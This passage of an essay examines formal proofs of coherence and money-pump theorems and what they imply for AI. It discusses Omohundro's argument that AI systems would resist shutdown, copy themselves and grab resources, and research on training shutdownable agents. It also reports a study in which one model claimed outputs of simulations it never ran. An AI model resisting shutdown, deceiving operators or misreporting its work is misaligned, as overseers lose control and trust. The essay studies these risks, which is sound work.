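Lederman had already done some of this auditing without Lean in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. He lists four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but Aumann's one-sentence summary leaves out. One is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and another is that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

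Lichtenberg (2026) covered the Lean work for Fortune in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*. Fortune first described the proof as "broken" in the headline. The gap was an assumption that Aumann had stated without proving.

Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, asked what the formalization had taught anyone, since people had known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. A commenter replied that it needs less than a common prior, because the two people only have to agree on the probability of the disputed event given C, the smallest event that is common knowledge. Brandenburger (2026) gives an agreement theorem that needs no common prior, information partitions or knowledge operators.

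The commenter is right. C divides into the situations that the first person can tell apart, and that person's posterior is *a* in each of them. Their probability given C is an average of these posteriors, so it is also *a*. By the same reasoning, the second person's probability given C is their posterior, *b*. If the two agree on the probability given C, then *a* = *b*.

In this setting, though, the weaker hypothesis is just an averaged form of the conclusion. A common prior is a stronger assumption, but one can state it without mentioning C or the disputed event. A money-pump theorem can have the same problem, since the weakest hypothesis under which an agent pays in a given tree is that it pays there. An author should weaken the hypotheses only as far as they still describe the agent's preferences and how it chooses.

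## What a checked theorem would support in arguments about AI

The argument that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility has four steps, and a proof assistant can check at most two of them. Omohundro (2009) gave an early version in *AGI-08 Talk*, about a chess-playing robot. In his example, the robot would resist shutdown because it can't play chess when switched off, and it would also copy itself onto other machines and steal resources.

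Exploitation explains why the robot would have a utility function. Competitors profit from weaknesses such as cyclic preferences, but only those they have found. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for every weakness it could have, and to remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources.

The steps are these, and *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* defends the second and third at more length:

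1. Capable systems avoid sure losses.
2. Agents that avoid sure losses satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
3. Agents that satisfy the axioms act as if they maximize expected utility.
4. Agents that maximize expected utility protect themselves, guard their goals and gather resources.

| Step | Kind of claim | What a checked theorem could certify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empirical | Nothing |
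| 2 | Mathematical, once someone fixes a model of choice | Acyclic preferences for a sophisticated agent, by `no_loss_iff_acyclic`, but not completeness, because `safe_policy` gives a way to avoid loss without it |
| 3 | Mathematical | All of it |
| 4 | Mostly empirical | Only what follows for a stated utility function and environment |

Parsert and Kaliszyk's Isabelle proof already covers the third step. Li's *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) covers it in Lean, but its continuity axiom needs repair. Neither proof covers the second step, though readers could easily assume otherwise because Omohundro's talk attributes the second and third steps to a single "expected utility theorem".

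None of the four steps is normative. The philosophers' Dutch book argument ends with the premise that an agent open to a sure loss is irrational. A prediction about AI needs the first step instead, so the hypotheses of the money-pump theorems have to describe how a system actually chooses. If a system keeps to its plans, `foresee` is the wrong model of it, even if Gustafsson is right that rational agents ignore the past.

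### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, objected to the move from the third step to the fourth. The standard example is a robot that only twitches. It maximizes utility in the same trivial way as an agent that follows Thornley's policy for avoiding losses, and so does every other agent:

```lean
theorem any_behavior {S A : Type*} (π : S → A) :
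    ∃ U : (ℕ → S × A) → ℝ, ∀ h k : ℕ → S × A,
      (∀ t, (h t).2 = π (h t).1) →      -- h follows the policy
      (∃ t, (k t).2 ≠ π (k t).1) →      -- k departs from it
      U k < U h
```

`S` is the set of situations, which can include everything that has happened so far, and `A` is the set of actions. The one-line proof sets `U` to 1 for histories that follow the policy and 0 for the rest. If the agent randomizes, any action that the policy sometimes takes counts as following it.

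*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates the objection that maximizing a utility function doesn't make behavior goal-directed, because any behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behavior is goal-directed. It describes this argument as technically sound but missing an important connection between coherence and goals.

The objection also applies to money pumps. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes a hypothetical airline that boasts of having money-pumped a traveler who paid to end up back home. The traveler isn't worried, because the trip was worth the money.

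The outcomes in `upfront_pump` can be of any type, including complete histories. If they are complete histories, the four endings of the three-offer tree are all different, and the agent's choices fit an ordinary ranking, with A− first, then B, then C, then A. The only sign that the agent has lost anything is the hypothesis `fee`, that it prefers A to A−, and no choice in the tree tests this.

A formal statement meant to predict behavior therefore has to restrict what the preferences range over. Suppose utility depends only on the professor's final contract and money, and more money is always better. No such function fits a professor who pays $60 to end with the original contract. But the theorem can't show that the system in question cares only about contracts and money, so someone has to argue for that separately.

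### Resources, simple goals and training

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* restricts preferences to things an agent can trade. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. The first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and the second only if it is worth at most 2.

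The essay's general claim is that if no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some rearrangement would have left the agent with more of one fruit and no less of any other. This claim has the same either-or form as the Dutch book theorem, and a relative of Farkas' lemma proves it if the agent can make the trades in any quantity. The restriction on preferences is that Alice wants more of each fruit.

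Without that assumption about quantities, the result holds only approximately. In another example from the essay, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. The administrator's choices should fit a single price per life, say $500,000. But if $4 million is left and the next-best option saves 15 lives for $5 million, the administrator may have to settle for one that saves 8 lives for $4 million.

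It is natural to restrict preferences to resources, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them. This reply works for systems whose goal is to bring about some outcome in the world. It doesn't work for the twitching robot, and it works only partly for a chess engine, whose goal is to win but which can choose only among legal moves and so can't buy more computers.

Another reply is that real systems have simple goals. Bales suggests two reasons to expect this: simple utility functions are easier to compute with, and successful agents may generally be biased toward simplicity. A limit on complexity makes the claim informative. Fewer than 1,024 programs are shorter than 10 bits, but a system that answers yes or no in 20 situations has more than a million possible policies. Each utility function of the kind in `any_behavior` fits only one policy, so most policies don't maximize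 any such function that a program this short can compute.

Requiring goals to be simple rules out most policies, but not the twitching policy that prompted the objection, because "always twitch" is about as simple as a goal can be.

Training may be a better source of restrictions. If developers reward a system for the results it achieves, training will tend to remove habits that waste money or energy, including going in circles, and would also penalize a preference for having done so. This is a good reason to expect systems with preferences about results, but it depends on what developers reward and on how well the trained behavior carries over to new situations. AI Impacts describes a "force" toward goal-directed behavior, which seems the right word because the strength of a force has to be measured.

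### Would an advanced system avoid exploitation?

Bales, whose paper on whether AI will avoid exploitation was mentioned at the start, doubts the first step too. The usual argument for it is that developers, competition and eventually AI systems themselves will push AI strongly towards competence, and that exploitable preferences make AI less competent. Bales replies that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation probably outweigh its benefits.

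The benefits of satisfying the axioms are smaller than they look because a system may never receive the offers that would exploit it. Somebody has to know its preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to trade. If its preferences form a cycle that includes a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can run the money pump. An exploiter can also use fraud, threats or better knowledge of the stock market, which all work on agents that satisfy every axiom.

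Making a system coherent takes work that could have gone into making it better at finance, for example. It also takes computation. Deciding exactly as an expected-utility maximizer would is intractable if the system describes the world in enough detail, although approximations can take little computation. Doty's reduction shows the same difficulty for bets. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* argues that a system will still look coherent to people who can't find its mistakes.

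The third drawback is a direct problem for Omohundro's self-improving system. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor without the cycle. The successor might prefer A to C and pay to swap C for A. The original system considers that swap a change for the worse, so it has a reason to keep the cycle. Omohundro himself expects systems to protect their present goals.

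Company boards show that an organization can survive with exploitable preferences. In Bales's example, a majority of a three-person board prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. The Upfront Money Pump works on such a board even if its members look ahead. The board starts with X and is offered X minus a small fee, then Y if it refuses, then Z if it refuses again. At the third offer a majority would take Z, so at the second a majority would take Y, and so at the first a majority takes X minus the fee. All three members would rather have kept X for free. Yet many boards vote by majority, presumably because nobody makes them offers like these or because voting has other advantages.

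`no_loss_iff_acyclic` derives acyclic preferences from the assumption that the agent avoids loss in every finite tree, but training and competition can at most make a system avoid loss in trees like the ones it meets. An agent that met only a single offer would avoid loss there whatever cycle its preferences contained.

Bales ends with a weaker claim, that pressure to avoid exploitation will push systems to approximate expected-utility maximizers, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. That is plausible, but one of Bales's objections may have less force for AI than for people, because a bookmaker can rarely find out a stranger's preferences in advance, while anyone with access to a language model can test offers on a copy first.

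### Lacking a preference about shutdown

Completeness is the axiom whose failure has the clearest practical use. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) cites several theorems showing that agents will often have an incentive to prevent or cause their own shutdown. All of them assume complete preferences. Thornley argues that incomplete preferences don't force an agent into losses. If that is right, developers could try to avoid the theorems' conclusion by building agents with incomplete preferences.

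Thornley proposes training agents to satisfy Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything the agent does until shutdown. The agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths. For example, it may prefer making more money before a Friday shutdown to making less, but have no preference between either of those outcomes and any outcome where it runs until Sunday.

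The earlier *The Shutdown Problem* combined this idea with a principle called Timestep Dominance. The latest version of Thornley's proposal, from July 2026, instead proves that POST and some further conditions imply a principle called Neutrality+. This principle applies when two options each give a positive probability to the same finite set of trajectory lengths. It says that the agent chooses the option with the larger sum of expected utilities, where the sum includes the option's expected utility given each length.

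The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the sum, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. In this made-up example, resisting shutdown uses up resources worth 1 unit of utility:

| Option | Chance of early shutdown | Utility if early | Utility if late | Expected utility | Sum used by Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 | 4 |

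A Neutrality+ agent accepts shutdown where an expected-utility maximizer resists it. But if resisting took no resources, the sums for resisting and accepting would be equal, and Neutrality+ wouldn't settle the choice. Neutrality+ also doesn't stop an agent from deceiving its operators if deception raises its utility at every length. A formal proof would be useful because it would list the further conditions as hypotheses that developers could try to test.

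The training method is to run an agent repeatedly through the same environment and pay it less for lengths it has already chosen often. If *k* lengths are available and the agent has chosen its current one *a* times before run *i*, the reward is

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × (the share it collects of the coins available at that length),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in both of the first two runs. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long trajectory and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't take turns. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

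Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tested the method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They trained simple agents, each on a single gridworld, a small maze with coins and a button that delays shutdown. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 mazes and tested them on 200 new ones, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training maze. They also fine-tuned a language model on 400 written descriptions of such mazes, each with five possible courses of action.

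| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Neural network trained with A2C | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 1.0 | 0.96 |

PPO and A2C are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Usefulness is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths and 0 if it always chooses the same one. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. The two networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks trained to collect coins in the ordinary way, perhaps because the randomness reduced overfitting.

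These results are encouraging for POST, but they don't test whether an agent accepts shutdown. A perfectly neutral agent still presses the delay button half the time. Neutrality+ doesn't apply to that choice, because pressing the button guarantees the long trajectory and not pressing it guarantees the short one. The safety claim is about uncertain environments where resisting shutdown has some downside, and it still depends on Thornley's proof.

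The agent chooses at random between a short and a long trajectory even when the coins on one of them change in value, so its preferences over trajectories are incomplete. But the scores don't show that its preferences are incomplete in every sense. An agent that cared only about its share of the coins available at its chosen length would behave the same way, but it would be indifferent between the two trajectories. Whether an agent satisfies completeness, like whether it maximizes utility, depends on what its preferences range over. Which description is right makes no difference to the operators if the agent behaves the same way.

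### Dutch books in language models

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state. They used questions about future events, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes, and asked three models for the probabilities of related events. There were 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules:

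- Normalization: the probabilities of events that exclude one another and cover every possibility add up to 1.
- Monotonicity: an event is at least as probable as any event that implies it.
- Extensionality: two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

For example, a model might assign a probability of 0.3 to a score of at least 95% and 0.2 to a score of at least 90%. A bookmaker sells it a bet on the first outcome and buys from it a bet on the second, each paying 1. The model pays 0.1 net and can't get that back, because whenever the first bet pays, so does the second.

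When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked all the related questions in one chat, the rate fell sharply for all three models, to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The third model, Qwen 2.5 32B, is older and doesn't use step-by-step reasoning.

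The Dutch book theorem applies whether the agent is a single chat or the model as a whole, and no theorem determines which of these we should worry about. In these tests, the newer models are close to coherent within each chat but easy to exploit across chats, much as four people with coherent credences can quote prices that together allow an arbitrage. A company that let thousands of chats trade from one account would be easy to exploit in the same way.

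The percentages don't show how much a bookmaker could win. Extensionality fails if a model answers 0.30 in one chat and 0.31 in another, but the guaranteed profit is only 0.01 per bet. The models only stated probabilities, so the study has to assume they would bet at those prices.

Filbry and colleagues also tested updating, using a game of 20 questions about 40 animals. They compared each model's new probabilities with those that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own estimates of how likely each answer was. Models soon drifted from the rule without reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B with reasoning stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The Lewis–Teller bets exploit this kind of inconsistency, and the bookmaker can learn the model's update plan by running a copy on hypothetical answers.

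In a second task, the models had to identify invented proteins from experimental results, using probabilities the researchers supplied. With reasoning, the newer models got almost exactly the right answers when a formula existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified when a problem required a simulation, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported the output of simulations it hadn't run. With a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. So how closely a model follows the rules depends on the computation available to it, as Bales's point about the resources needed to follow them would suggest.

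The study concerns only credences, so it doesn't test the preference axioms that the argument about expected utility needs. A similar test for preferences would first ask a model to choose between options two at a time, in one chat and across several, and look for a cycle. It would then put the options into the three-offer tree and see whether the model pays the fee. `upfront_pump` implies that a model with a cycle will pay if it chooses by backward induction and the fee is small enough. If the model keeps A, at least one of those hypotheses is false, and only further tests can show which.
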